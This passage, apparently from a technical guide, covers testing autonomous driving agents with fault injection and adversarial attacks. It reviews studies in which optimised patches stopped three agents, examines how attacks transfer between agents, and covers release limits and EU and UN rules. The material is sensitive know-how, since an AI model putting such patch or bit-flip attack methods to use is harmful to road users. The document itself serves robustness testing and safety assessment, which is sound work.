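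A score can also reward the wrong decision. Bulat and colleagues placed two parked cars on either side of a CARLA road and narrowed the gap between them in twelve steps, from 3.64 m to zero. They ran each agent at every width with three traffic seeds. The test car is 1.84 m wide and needs 2.30 m with mirrors and some clearance, so the four narrowest gaps count as blocked and the correct response is to stop.

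| Agent | Mean driving score, passable gaps | Mean driving score, blocked gaps | Stops at blocked gaps (of 12 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 75.5 | 52.2 | 0 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 86.7 | 44.0 | 3 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.1 | 40.6 | 12 |
| HiP-AD | 87.7 | 39.2 | 11 |
| TransFuser v6 | 76.9 | 39.1 | 12 |
| Rule-based expert | 69.9 | 37.8 | 12 |
| BridgeDrive | 76.0 | 36.1 | 0 |

SimLingo hit the parked cars in all twelve runs and got the highest score on the blocked gaps. The three agents that always stopped scored between 37.8 and 40.6. This is because the score multiplies route completion by penalties. If the gap is 40% of the way along the route, a car that stops there can score at most 40, while a car that scrapes past one vehicle and finishes scores 60 under the older penalties. BridgeDrive also never stopped but scored lowest, so neither behaviour consistently scores higher.

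In a fault campaign, this could reverse a result. Suppose a clean agent stops at a blocked gap and scores 39, and a blurred camera makes it drive through and score 52. In the matched comparison, the fault would appear to improve the driving by 13 points.

### Failure-boundary profiles

Bulat and colleagues separate the decision to go from the ability to get through. They vary one measured quantity x, such as the width of a gap or the time between oncoming cars, and estimate two curves for each agent:

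commitment(x) = probability that the agent attempts the passage at x

competence(x) = probability that it passes without contact at x

Together, the curves form a failure-boundary profile. The boundary x* is the value at which a curve crosses one half. If the outcomes are mixed, the boundary comes from fitting

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − x*)))

where β determines how steep the curve is. This form applies when a larger x makes the passage easier, and the sign of β reverses when it makes it harder. If the agent fails at every value up to some point and passes at every value beyond it, there is no curve to fit, and the boundary lies between the two neighbouring values. A bootstrap over the runs at each value gives an interval for a fitted boundary.

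For TransFuser v6, the commitment boundary between the parked cars is 2.82 m and the competence boundary is 2.84 m, so it seldom attempts a gap it cannot pass. However, it refused 8 of its 24 runs at passable widths. SimLingo attempts every gap, including the closed one, but passes cleanly only from 3.38 m. Gaps between 2.30 m and 3.38 m are wide enough, but it usually hits a parked car. Gaps below 2.30 m are too narrow to pass, and it should not attempt them.

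Decision accuracy summarises the two kinds of correct decision:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of clean passes at passable values + share of stops at blocked values)

An agent that always stops has a decision accuracy of 0.5, and one that always goes does no better. On the parked cars and two tests with oncoming traffic, the rule-based expert averages 0.74 (interval 0.67 to 0.81), TransFuser v6 0.60 (0.53 to 0.68) and SimLingo 0.28. The intervals of the expert and TransFuser v6 overlap, so their order is uncertain. BridgeDrive has the lowest decision accuracy, 0.26, despite having the fourth-highest driving score in this comparison.

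The labels are partly a convention. One gap labelled blocked is 2.07 m wide, which is wider than the car but narrower than the required 2.30 m, and one version of PlanT 2.0 drove through it without contact in all three runs. Bulat and colleagues left such runs out of decision accuracy. They also counted this gap as passable in a separate check and varied the safety margin for oncoming traffic. The best two and the worst two agents stayed the same, while those in the middle changed places.

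Decision accuracy can also hide a change. Bulat and colleagues retrained a warehouse robot's network on demonstrations, and its average decision accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.50. On a set of obstacles not included in the retraining, clean passes rose from 11 of 35 to 35 of 35, but stops at blocked gaps fell from 15 of 15 to none. The robot's failure to stop is visible only when the two shares are reported separately.

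Bulat and colleagues did not inject faults, but testers can record one profile for a clean agent and another for the same agent with a fault. If the fault raises only the commitment boundary, the agent has become more cautious and may block traffic. If it raises only the competence boundary, the agent attempts gaps it can no longer pass, which is more dangerous. Completion rates would fall in both cases.

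Testing twelve gap widths with three seeds each takes 36 runs per condition, or under three hours at 4.5 minutes per run. With this many runs, testers can detect only large shifts. The interval for TransFuser v6's commitment boundary is 2.59 to 3.06 m, so a fault that moved the boundary by 20 cm would probably go unnoticed. Testers can add runs near the clean boundary, where the outcome is most likely to change, and use fewer at the widest gaps, where a mild fault is unlikely to matter.

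## Repeating a campaign on a different agent

Piazzesi and colleagues tested a single agent, so readers can't tell which of their findings apply to other agents. Testers who repeat the campaign on a second agent have to find out whether the injection code runs on it, whether the same disturbance does the same harm, and whether agents keep their ranking when the harness or the trained copy changes. Even if the code runs on every agent, it may measure something different on each.

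### Running the same injection code

The 2022 injection code is built into one agent's program and written for its single camera, internal variables and five waypoints. A tester would have to rewrite most of it for an agent with three cameras, a LiDAR or a text prompt. Editing the source gives access to everything in the agent, but each rewrite can introduce small differences that could be mistaken for differences between agents.

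The alternative is to inject through an interface that many agents share. Agents written for the CARLA Leaderboard have a function that the harness calls at every step:

command = run_step(sensor data, time)

A tester can alter the sensor data before this call or the command after it, and can reuse the same code on every agent that has the function.

PCLA, the framework by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, lets a tester switch between such agents by changing a name. The tester supplies the agent's name, a route, a vehicle and a connection to CARLA. PCLA then mounts the sensors the agent needs, converts the route into GPS coordinates and returns a command for each frame. The Leaderboard's own code requires CARLA 0.9.10 and lets testers set the number of other road users but not their starting positions. PCLA removes both limits. Its first version contained nine agents with 17 training seeds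 between them, and it has since grown to 41 agents.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues list the 2022 campaign among the experiments that PCLA would have made quicker and easier. This is plausible for random disturbances to the images, but injecting faults into the network and running attacks that use its gradient still require code written for each agent.

| Disturbance | Can one piece of code serve all agents? | Work that remains for each agent |
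|---|---|---|
| Altered sensor data | Yes | Adjusting to the number, position and resolution of the cameras |
| Late, lost or altered commands | Yes | None |
| Bit flip in a stored weight | Partly, by changing the weights file before the agent loads it | Finding the layers and the number format |
| Corrupted intermediate value | No | Inserting code into the network |
| Gradient attack on images or patches | No | Writing a loss for the agent's outputs and obtaining the gradient |

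A shared interface also causes a problem with memory. Many agents store earlier images or past control errors, and each call to the function updates what they store. HopSkipJump needs about 2,200 trials for one image, so sending them all through the function would update the agent's memory as if it had driven through 2,200 moments. The tester has to save the memory before the trials and restore it after each one.

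The same problem affects activation checks, which need two outputs for each frame. One solution is for the harness to run a second copy of the agent on the clean image at each step and record its command without applying it. This doubles the agent's computation, but the comparison then works for any agent with the shared function. Because it compares only commands, it can't detect that an attack moved the waypoints if the controller cancelled the change.

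### Moving agents to another simulator

In *PCLA-Bridge*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella (2026) extend the framework so that agents can run without CARLA. They ran eight unmodified agents, including SimLingo and Learning by Cheating (the agent from the 2022 campaign), in three other simulators. MetaDrive has simple graphics, AWSIM has photorealistic graphics, and AlpaSim reconstructs real streets from recorded drives.

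Each simulator needs an adapter that translates the agent's commands, reconciles coordinates and steering directions, and matches the sensors. Only agents that drive entirely from sensor data can move between simulators this way. PlanT 2.0, for example, cannot, because it depends on exact object positions that only the original simulator supplies.

An adapter can act as a fault. In AlpaSim, a sign error in how the car's position was handled made the position inconsistent with the GPS signal the agent received, until the developers corrected it. AlpaSim also provides no LiDAR data, so the adapter fills those inputs with zeros. An agent that normally uses LiDAR therefore has a permanent sensor fault even in its clean runs.

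The table shows how far, in metres, four of the agents travelled along the route, first in an easier scene and then in a harder one.

| Agent | MetaDrive | AWSIM | AlpaSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser v5 | 116; 117 | 163; 24 | 13; 42 |
| SimLingo | 130; 73 | 0; 11 | 80; 39 |
| Learning by Cheating | 85; 85 | 18; 0 | 39; 40 |
| NEAT | 42; 18 | 0; 9 | 26; 38 |

All eight agents ran in all three simulators, but this doesn't show that they drove well. SimLingo never moved in the easier AWSIM scene, so attacks meant to stop the car could not be tested on it there. A tester who moves a campaign to another simulator needs new clean runs there and should drop scenes in which the agent barely moves without an attack. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues leave the transfer of attacks between simulators to future work.

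### Stopping and steering attacks on three agents

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2025 study from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether one kind of attack works on several agents. Wong and colleagues chose three camera-driven agents from the Leaderboard. NEAT's network predicts waypoints, Rails's predicts driving commands, and TCP's predicts both.

The experiments used two places in one CARLA town, a straight road and a right turn. With no patch, all three agents passed both without an infraction. Each patch was optimised on recordings of its target agent, from five drives along the straight road or eight through the turn. The stopping attack used one patch of 4 m², and the steering attack used two of 6 m².

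On the straight road, the stopping attack made all three agents stop and fail to complete their routes. TCP did not stop for a patch of random noise, so the optimised pattern mattered, not just the presence of an unfamiliar object.

Wong and colleagues tried the steering attack only on TCP and NEAT. The patches were meant to send the car into the oncoming lane on the straight road and to make it drive straight ahead at the turn. They changed the direction of the predicted waypoints, but the cars stayed on course.

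| Agent | Stopping patch | Steering patches | Steering patches with the agent's route rules off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Car stopped | Waypoints changed, car stayed in its lane | Car left its lane |
| NEAT | Car stopped | Waypoints changed, car steered normally | Car still steered normally |
| Rails | Car stopped | Not tested | Not tested |

A rule outside the network protected TCP. If the waypoints point too far away from the next GPS target on the route, TCP steers towards that target instead. NEAT has a similar rule, but switching it off didn't make the attack succeed. Wong and colleagues think that NEAT's PID controller absorbed the change.

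A follow-up test replaced the predicted direction with a constant left turn. Both cars left their lanes only when the rules were off. NEAT's controller therefore does pass on a large, lasting error. The patches probably failed because the error they caused was too small or too brief.

These rules replace only the steering angle, so they don't override the network's command to stop. This may explain why the stopping attack worked more widely. Wong and colleagues calculate from the Leaderboard's routes that TCP's rules alone make steering attacks impossible at 30% or more of the locations in the town. That protection depends on a correct GPS position, which the adversary in their study could not alter.

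Rails doesn't use GPS targets, so it has no such rule, and a steering attack might have worked on it. The agent in the 2022 campaign didn't use them either, which may have helped the Basic Iterative Method steer it off the road in every run. The same attack could do less harm to TCP.

The study is small. Wong and colleagues report repeating only the stopping test on TCP. The agent stopped in all three independent runs, which is still compatible with a true success rate of 37%. Stopping attacks can therefore work on agents with quite different outputs, but the study doesn't establish how often they would work on other streets.

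### Replaying an attack or optimising it again

Wong and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each of the three agents. Their study shows that the method works on all three, but it does not show that one printed patch would stop them all.

A tester can repeat an attack on another agent by replaying it or by optimising it again. To replay it, the tester applies the same patch or pixel changes to the new agent. This measures the risk from an adversary who lacks that agent's weights, and it shows whether the agents share a weakness. To optimise it again, the tester repeats the optimisation on the new agent with the same limits on strength and computing time. This measures how much harm an adversary who has the weights could do.

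Reusing an attack on a second agent and optimising a new attack for that agent can give opposite impressions of which agent is more robust. Suppose a patch optimised for agent A lowers A's completion rate from 90% to 30% and B's from 90% to 85%. B looks much more robust, but only A faced a patch made for it. A patch optimised for B might lower B's rate to 20%. Testers should therefore compare the agents using attacks optimised for each one.

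*Off the Rails* reports both kinds of result for DiffusionDrive and three planners from the GTRS family. The attack could change each pixel of the front camera's image by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. When optimised for each planner, it changed the selected path in every scenario and produced collision rates of 26–51%. Pixel changes optimised for one planner had almost no effect when replayed on a planner from the other family, and some effect on another planner in the same family. The test used NAVSIM, so it shows dangerous plans rather than crashes in closed loop.

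Related agents don't always share a weakness, however. *UniAda* (2026) replayed changes optimised for an older agent, CILRS, on its close relative CILR, and all three attack methods it compared transferred weakly. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), by contrast, patches made for one version of TCP transferred well to two other TCP models. They reached 100% on one measure of success, and on the other measure they did about as well as when the adversary knew the weights. All three models use the same type of image network, although their later layers differ. One of the two target models had received further training, so a patch may survive an update to the car's software.

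Patches also transferred well between three vision-language driving models in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026). They scored 0.73 to 0.92 on the other models, where 1.00 is a patch's score on the model it was made for. The paper attributes this mainly to a shared image encoder, the part that turns pixels into features. That is hard to establish with only three models, and patches made for LeapVAD transferred nearly as well to OmniDrive, which uses a different encoder (0.87), as to Dolphins, which uses a similar one (0.92).

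Replays also need a control that uses random noise of the same size as the attack. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) took images that attack a road-mapping network and fed them to the driving model VAD. For one attack goal, three kinds of attack (natural-looking scene changes, pixel noise and patches) each moved VAD's path by about 0.44–0.45 m. When different attacks have such similar effects, the model may be reacting to any change in the image.

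Hostile traffic is easier to replay on a different agent because it doesn't target a particular network. Xu and colleagues found that many scenes chosen because they made one model fail also made other models fail.

To study transfer systematically, testers can make an attack for each agent and run every attack on every agent. Five agents give 25 combinations, of which 5 run an attack on the agent it was made for and 20 replay it on a different agent. Adding a random control for each agent brings the total to 30 conditions. At 100 runs per condition and 4.5 minutes per run, the test takes 3,000 runs, or 225 machine-hours.

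### Giving a disturbance the same strength

The same settings may produce a stronger or weaker disturbance on another agent. A 10-pixel shift moves objects by about 3 degrees in the 2022 agent's image, but by 1.1 degrees in an image 1,024 pixels wide with the same field of view. Testers should therefore specify a tilt in degrees, a patch in metres and a delay in seconds, and convert these values for each agent.

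Patches complicate repeating a campaign because the agents in the Carnegie Mellon study differ in camera number and resolution. Wong and colleagues expected that one patch size would not work well across agents, and used patches with more pixels for agents with higher-resolution images. Testers who also let the printed size vary should report that size, since a patch that has to be twice as wide is harder for an adversary to place.

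Faults inside the network can't be copied directly from one agent to another. A flipped bit in the thousandth weight of one network has no counterpart in another, where that weight may belong to a different layer. Testers can keep the rule for choosing the fault, such as "the highest exponent bit of a random weight in the first layer", and draw new faults for each agent. If they used a search to find critical bits, they have to repeat it on each new agent.

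### When the harness steers for the agent

Even a correct set of attacks can produce a misleading ranking if the harness does part of the driving. In October 2026, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found this problem in Bench2Drive. Its default controller calculates one steering angle from the agent's waypoints and another from the next target point on the route. It uses the route angle if that angle is smaller or if the tracking error is large. In some scenarios, it used the route angle in more than half of all frames.

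Suppose the waypoints give a steering angle of 20 degrees to the left to avoid a stopped car, while the route target lies 2 degrees to the left. The controller steers 2 degrees, and the car may hit the obstacle. If an attack had caused the 20-degree angle on an empty road, the controller would have cancelled the attack's effect. The controller can therefore mask both good decisions and successful attacks.

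Aghajanzadeh and colleagues reran two agents, UniAD and VAD, on ten routes without this replacement. In a further test, they also corrected the target point's position. For comparison, they ran a program that ignores all sensors, drives at 5 m/s and steers towards the route target.

| Condition | UniAD, driving score | VAD, driving score | Program without sensors, driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
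| Default controller | 53.42 | 52.37 | 48.57 |
| Agent's own steering | 19.76 | 52.49 | – |
| Agent's own steering and corrected target points | 26.06 | 59.32 | – |

UniAD is one point ahead of VAD with the default controller and 33 points behind when both use their own steering. Ten routes is a small sample, and the number UniAD completed successfully fell from three to none. But its 34-point loss is far larger than the roughly 5-point variation between seeds that Wang and colleagues reported for another agent. VAD's change of 0.12 points is too small to be meaningful.

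The order also reverses on the full set of 220 routes, though by less. In a comparison of published results, *MOVER* lists a driving score of 45.81 for UniAD and 42.35 for VAD. With both corrections, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues measured 37.58 for UniAD and 46.18 for VAD. UniAD loses about 8 points on the full set, compared with 27 on the ten routes, so the smaller set probably exaggerates the problem. The other six agents they evaluated don't send their waypoints to this controller.

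This could distort an attack campaign. Blurring camera images, for example, would not affect the program without sensors. In a table of relative losses, that program would rank as the most robust agent, with a clean score only 5 points below UniAD's. An agent whose controller mostly follows the route would gain part of the same advantage.

The target points were also wrong in both agents' clean runs. In the training data, the point was typically 5 m ahead of the car. During evaluation, the median distance was 65 m for UniAD and 17 m for VAD, because the harness used a much sparser version of the route. For UniAD, the point was behind the car in 14% of frames. The route command comes from the same place on the route as the target point, so an instruction such as "turn right" could also arrive at the wrong moment.

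The correction reduced the median distance to about 6 m for both agents. Their scores rose by 6 to 7 points, but with only ten routes, part of that gain could be chance. The correction was incomplete, since in VAD's runs the share of frames with the target behind the car rose from 0.6% to 12.7%, at moments when the car had left its route.

The rules in TCP and NEAT are part of the agents, so a car running TCP would have them too, and switching them off is useful only for finding out why an attack failed. But Bench2Drive's controller is part of the benchmark, and a real car may not have the protection it gives. The main results should therefore come from runs with the controller that the car will use. The log of every run should contain both the angle from the agent's waypoints and the angle that the car applied, so that testers can count how often something replaced the agent's choice.

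Disturbances alone can also change how agents rank. SimLingo was slightly ahead of TransFuser++ on Fail2Drive's ordinary routes but behind it on the unfamiliar ones. The choice of measure can also change the ranking, as it did when Bulat and colleagues compared driving score with decision accuracy. A ranking therefore applies to a particular harness, disturbance and measure, and testers should check whether it holds when each of these changes.

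### Variation between trained copies

Agents that differ only in their training seed can drive differently. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, and one training run can produce many.

*Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (2020) trained each of its agents with five seeds. It reports that the training seed was the main cause of variation in the results, ahead of the simulator's randomness. Agents were much weaker then, but copies of an agent trained with different seeds still differ.

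*MOVER* compares three ways of further training a current agent on the 220 Bench2Drive routes, with three training seeds each. The main method averaged 96.52 (standard deviation between seeds 0.65), and a simpler version averaged 95.92 (0.40). The main method did better with every seed, by 0.35 to 1.10 points, but the 95% interval for the average gain of 0.60 runs from −0.47 to 1.67. One of the agents it builds on had a published average of 96.34 but scored 95.35 in a single new run. A one-point difference between two clean agents at this level may therefore come from the choice of trained copy or from chance in the runs.

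Copies whose clean scores agree this closely can still respond differently to an attack. Suppose an attack lowers the completion rate of three copies by 10, 13 and 25 percentage points. The average loss is 16 points, with a standard deviation of 7.9. The tester can measure each copy's loss precisely, but three copies give only a rough estimate of the design's average loss, with a 95% interval that runs from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 36.

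The number of separately trained copies a campaign needs depends on what the tester wants to show. A tester checking a single checkpoint before a company releases it needs only that checkpoint. To show that one design resists attacks better than another, the tester needs several copies of each design and must optimise the attacks for each copy. PCLA can help with this comparison because 12 of the 17 training seeds in its first version belong to TransFuser++ models.

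Retraining also makes some old results unusable. A bit flip that was dangerous in one copy may be harmless in the next, because the weights have new values. Patches may carry over, as in *Beyond Crash*, so testers can replay stored patches on a new copy as a quick first check. If the patches don't work, testers still have to optimise the attack again before they can say the new copy is less vulnerable.

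### What a campaign must publish

An agent's name isn't enough for someone else to repeat a campaign, because different models can share a name. *Beyond Crash* used three models called TCP. Two people can check whether they have identical weights by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. *Language2Drive* includes checksums in its reproduction materials and documents how it connects each model to CARLA.

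Detailed logs also let others correct errors without repeating the drives. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found mistakes in how Bench2Drive measures comfort. The correction needs only the car's position, speed and heading at each step, but none of the published results for the eight agents they examined included these data, so they had to rerun every agent on all 220 routes (1,760 drives).

| What to publish | Details | What others can't do without it |
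|---|---|---|
| Agent | Weights with a checksum, code version, training seed, controller and rules | Test the same copy |
| Harness | Simulator version, time step, route spacing, steering controller, treatment of invalid outputs | Separate the agent's driving from the harness's |
| Configurations | Route files, weather, traffic, all seeds, number of repeats | Drive the same clean runs |
| Injections | Code, settings in physical units, start and duration, patch images or lists of flipped bits | Replay the same disturbance |
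| Optimisation | Target agent, loss, limits on strength, number of steps, computing time | Make an equally strong attack for another agent |
| Results of every run | Outcome, activation, infractions, exposure, and runs excluded with the reason | Recalculate the intervals or use another failure rule |
| Logs for every step | Car's position and speed, network outputs, final commands | Find where something cancelled an attack, or correct a faulty measure |
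| Analysis | Planned comparisons, rules for counting failures, scripts | Check that nobody chose the comparisons after seeing the results |

Publishing a working patch for an agent that already drives on public roads would help attackers. Wong and colleagues believed that none of their three agents was in use in a real vehicle, so they did not face this problem. For an agent in use, testers can publish the procedure and results but give the patches and critical bits only to the manufacturer and those who check the campaign.

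## Using the results to decide on release

After a campaign measures an agent's failure rates, somebody has to decide whether the agent may drive on public roads. A team that sees the rates before setting limits on them can nearly always find limits that the agent meets. The limits therefore belong in the test plan, along with what happens if the agent exceeds each one.

### Limits and severity classes

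In the European Union, manufacturers largely set these limits themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. The manufacturer defines acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, based on accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art. A footnote gives an indicative value of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. The manufacturer must also show that the vehicle is no riskier than a manually driven one, overall and in each safety-relevant scenario.

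Setting a release condition for each scenario matters because an average can hide a bad result. The agent in the 2022 campaign completed 80% of its clean runs overall but only 50% in its worst configuration. It would therefore meet a 75% minimum on average but not in every configuration.

A campaign of 9,600 runs can't measure a rate as low as one death in ten million hours, so its limits have to be based on more frequent events, which testers can sort by severity. The values below are examples, not recommendations.

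| Failure | Limit | If the agent exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a person, or any collision above 30 km/h | No case that recurs in ten reruns, unless a careful driver would also have crashed | No release |
| Slower collision, lane departure or red-light violation | At most 4 percentage points more often than in clean runs | No release until a fix passes or the operating conditions exclude the disturbance |
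| Needless stop or harsh braking | At most 10 points more often than in clean runs | Release possible, with a date for the fix |

The team should compare the limit with the unfavourable end of the interval, not with the measured value. In the earlier example with 800 pairs of runs, a fault lowered completions by 3 points, with a margin of 2.1. The true fall could therefore be as large as 5.1 points, which would exceed a limit of 4 even though the measured fall does not. The team should treat this as a failure, or run a second batch if the plan already specified its size and a rule for combining the two results.

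Limits on route completion can also reward the wrong response to a severe fault. Under the EU regulation, a vehicle that can no longer drive because of a failure must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means stopping in the safest possible place and warning other road users. It should brake no harder than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe. At that rate, a stop from 50 km/h takes about 3.5 seconds and 24 m. Ceccarelli and Secci's agent finished some routes with a black camera image. Completion rate counts those routes as successes, but a driverless car that kept going like that in the EU would break the rule. For faults that blind the agent, the test plan should therefore count a controlled stop as the correct result.

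### Fixes, reruns and held-out injections

Engineers can respond to a failure by retraining the network, adding a rule or monitor around it, or excluding the condition in which it occurred from the operational design domain (the conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself). Excluding heavy rain, for example, helps only if the car can recognise it. The EU regulation requires vehicles to detect when they reach the limits of their domain and then stop safely. To check this, the tester has to add runs in which heavy rain starts halfway along the route.

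Retraining can change every weight, so a network that now handles blur may have become worse at something else. Bulat and colleagues' warehouse robot, for example, became worse at stopping after it was retrained. Testers therefore have to rerun the whole campaign after each retraining, including the clean runs, because the old baseline was measured on the old network. They can save time by starting with the failures that blocked the previous version and stopping if any of them recur. A new monitor also requires a full rerun, even though it doesn't change the network, because it may stop the car needlessly in clean runs.

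EU law similarly ties an approval to a particular version. The manufacturer assigns an identification number to the software relevant to the approval and must change a unit's identification when new software alters its function.

After the agent is retrained, the test team should inject new faults as well as rerunning the old ones. Suppose the agent fails with five patterns of raindrops on the lens, and the engineers add those patterns to the training data. If it then passes with the same five, it may have learned only those patterns. The team should keep other patterns out of the training data, and preferably an entire kind of fault, such as condensation, to see whether training on rain and dirt also helps with that. The team also needs to optimise adversarial patches again for the retrained agent, and should place the new ones at locations that the engineers haven't seen.

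Held-out injections become a weaker test each time they are reused. Suppose an agent that is slightly too weak has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the engineers submit five such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The engineers also learn something about the hidden tests from each failed attempt. The test team should therefore draw new injections for each release decision, using the same written rules, and release the used ones for development.

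An outside body can hold some tests back more credibly than the developer can. For the physical tests in the EU, the approval authority chooses the combinations of speed, target, position and road curvature. Under a proposal by the engineering association SAE for the new UN rules, summarised on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs (*ADS*, 2026), authorities could name situations missing from a manufacturer's evidence and ask for further tests. These tests would fill gaps in the evidence, but they wouldn't be truly hidden, because the manufacturer would learn the situations and agree on the test protocol beforehand, and could still tune the agent before testing.

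### From a crash rate in the campaign to one on the road

A campaign measures how often the agent crashes when a fault occurs. The risk on the road also depends on how often the fault occurs:

deaths per hour = λ × p × f

Here λ is the number of times the fault occurs per hour of driving, p is the added probability of a crash each time it occurs, and f is the average number of deaths per crash.

Suppose the front camera freezes for half a second. In the campaign, the freeze adds 4 percentage points to the crash rate when it starts just before a junction and 0.2 points elsewhere. If the tester starts half the freezes at junctions, the campaign average is 2.1%. But if the car spends only 5% of its driving time just before junctions, the correct average for the road is

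p = 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.39%

The campaign average would exaggerate the risk about fivefold. The tester therefore has to undo the emphasis on junctions when estimating road risk.

Now suppose one crash in 200 kills somebody. The result depends on how often the camera freezes:

| Frequency of the freeze | Added crashes | Added deaths per hour | Share of the indicative 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
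| Once in 100 hours | One in about 26,000 hours | 1.95 × 10⁻⁷ | 195% |
| Once in 1,000 hours | One in about 260,000 hours | 1.95 × 10⁻⁸ | 20% |
| Once in 100,000 hours | One in about 26 million hours | 1.95 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.2% |

The agent and its campaign results are the same in every row. In the first row, this one fault contributes almost twice the risk allowed for all causes together, while in the last row it contributes very little.

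Manufacturers can estimate λ for many faults from suppliers' data, endurance tests and test vehicle logs. The calculation can still be wrong if a fault tends to occur at dangerous moments. For example, glare from a low sun may coincide with rush-hour traffic. Multiplying its average frequency by the average crash probability would then underestimate the risk.

For attacks, λ is seldom known and can change abruptly. A particular patch may go unused for years, and then many people may copy it after a video shows that it works. A low number of past attacks is therefore weak evidence that future attacks will be rare. Attackers also choose the place where the patch does the most harm.

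The tester can instead turn the formula around and ask how frequent an attack would have to be to matter. Suppose a patch causes a crash in half of all encounters, again with one death in 200 crashes, and the manufacturer allows attacks a tenth of the indicative value, or 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. The limit is then

λ = 10⁻⁸ / (0.5 × 0.005) = 0.000004 per hour

or one encounter in 250,000 hours. According to an AFP report in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025. If each drove ten hours a day, one encounter every three days across all of them would use up the allowance. The manufacturer can't calculate whether that will happen, but it can plan how to notice the first cases and how quickly it could respond.

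Driving on public roads can't replace this chain of estimates before release. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death. The 8,000 robotaxis would take just over a year to do this, and the count would restart with a new software version. Xiao and colleagues also use simulation partly because road testing would require extremely large distances.

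### Checking the simulator against the road

All these numbers depend on p, which comes from the simulator. Its images may be too clean, its tyres may grip too well, or its pedestrians may not behave like real ones. A simulator can also reproduce fault-free driving accurately and still simulate a fault inaccurately, for example by blurring the image differently from a real lens.

Track tests can reveal such errors. Testers repeat selected campaign cases with a real car, at the same speed and with the same fault, and compare the braking point and lane position as well as the outcome. Suppose blur delays braking by 4 m in the simulator and by 9 m on the track. The car may stop in time in both, but the simulator underestimates the delay by more than half, so its crash rates under blur are probably too low.

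The selection should include faults that looked harmless in simulation, which Tian and colleagues left out of their tests with a real car. Even if 30 randomly chosen harmless-looking cases all pass on the track, up to about one in ten such cases could still fail there.

Track tests are also artificial. Testers use soft dummies and moving platforms in place of people and cars, and a camera-driven agent may react differently to a foam car than to a real one. The EU regulation therefore requires these replacements to match the real objects in the characteristics that matter to the sensors. Testers may also modify the vehicle, but they must document the changes and ensure that these don't affect the results. An injection device on the test car therefore needs the same zero-strength control run as injection code in a simulator.

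Recorded drives are better for checking the simulator's images. A tester can rebuild a recorded street in the simulator, run the network on both versions of the same view and compare the waypoints. The tester can also add simulated dirt to a recorded image and compare it with a photograph taken through a dirty lens, which separates errors in the fault model from errors in the scene. Both comparisons are open-loop, so neither shows whether the car would recover from a wrong waypoint.

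Disagreement between simulators can help testers choose cases for the test track. Sorokin and colleagues call a failure invalid if it occurs in only some of their simulators. Before a release, however, testers should check such failures on the track rather than discard them.

Under EU law, manufacturers may use simulation to verify the safety concept, especially for scenarios that are difficult to stage. They must show what the tool is for, that it is valid for the scenario, and that its results correlate with physical tests. The authority can't grant approval on simulation alone and must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests.

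### What EU law requires on faults and attacks

Regulation 2022/1426 requires fault injection. The authority checks how the driving system reacts to a fault in any individual unit, which testers simulate by applying the corresponding output signals to electrical units or mechanical elements. The manufacturer must also show that perception is adequately robust to faulty sensor data and bad weather.

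This requirement fits conventional systems better than learned agents. A unit is the smallest part the assessment treats as a single item, which for a learned agent could be the whole driving computer. Cutting off that computer's output would test whether the car stops safely, but not what happens when a flipped bit produces a plausible but wrong path. The manufacturer's hazard analysis must cover that case, and a campaign with faults inside the network could supply the evidence. The fault check also tests one unit at a time, so it doesn't cover glare that disables the camera and LiDAR together.

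The requirements are less clear for attacks. The manufacturer must analyse cybersecurity threats under UN Regulation 155, and must consider intentional tampering and foreseeable misuse by other road users. Altering the camera signal clearly falls under these requirements. A printed patch beside the road is harder to classify because the attacker never touches the vehicle or its software. The minimum physical tests cover tasks such as lane keeping, cut-ins and avoiding pedestrians, but do not include optimised patches. A manufacturer could therefore pass them without testing the kind of attack that stopped all three agents in the study by Wong and colleagues.

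The rules also require a company to have a documented process for testing, tracking and correcting failures, and releasing the system. It must arrange periodic independent internal audits, for example every two years, and hold a safety management certificate valid for no more than three years. But the company still decides who signs off a release and which campaign results would stop it, so one company could block a release after any repeatable collision while another accepts a small number, and both would comply.

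The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) moved some of that discretion to the approval authorities for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, by letting them set the pass and fail criteria. The car may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. In return, the Commission began lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year for this use. A ban on all such collisions is easier to justify at parking speed, where a car can nearly always stop, than on an ordinary road.

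### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists them as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. AFP reports that the two texts are identical but fall under different international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules under the 1998 agreement, which doesn't include such recognition.

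The secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles told AFP that he expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a news agency report from the day after the vote, gives a timeline of roughly one month. The January date is safer to plan with because it comes from a named official.

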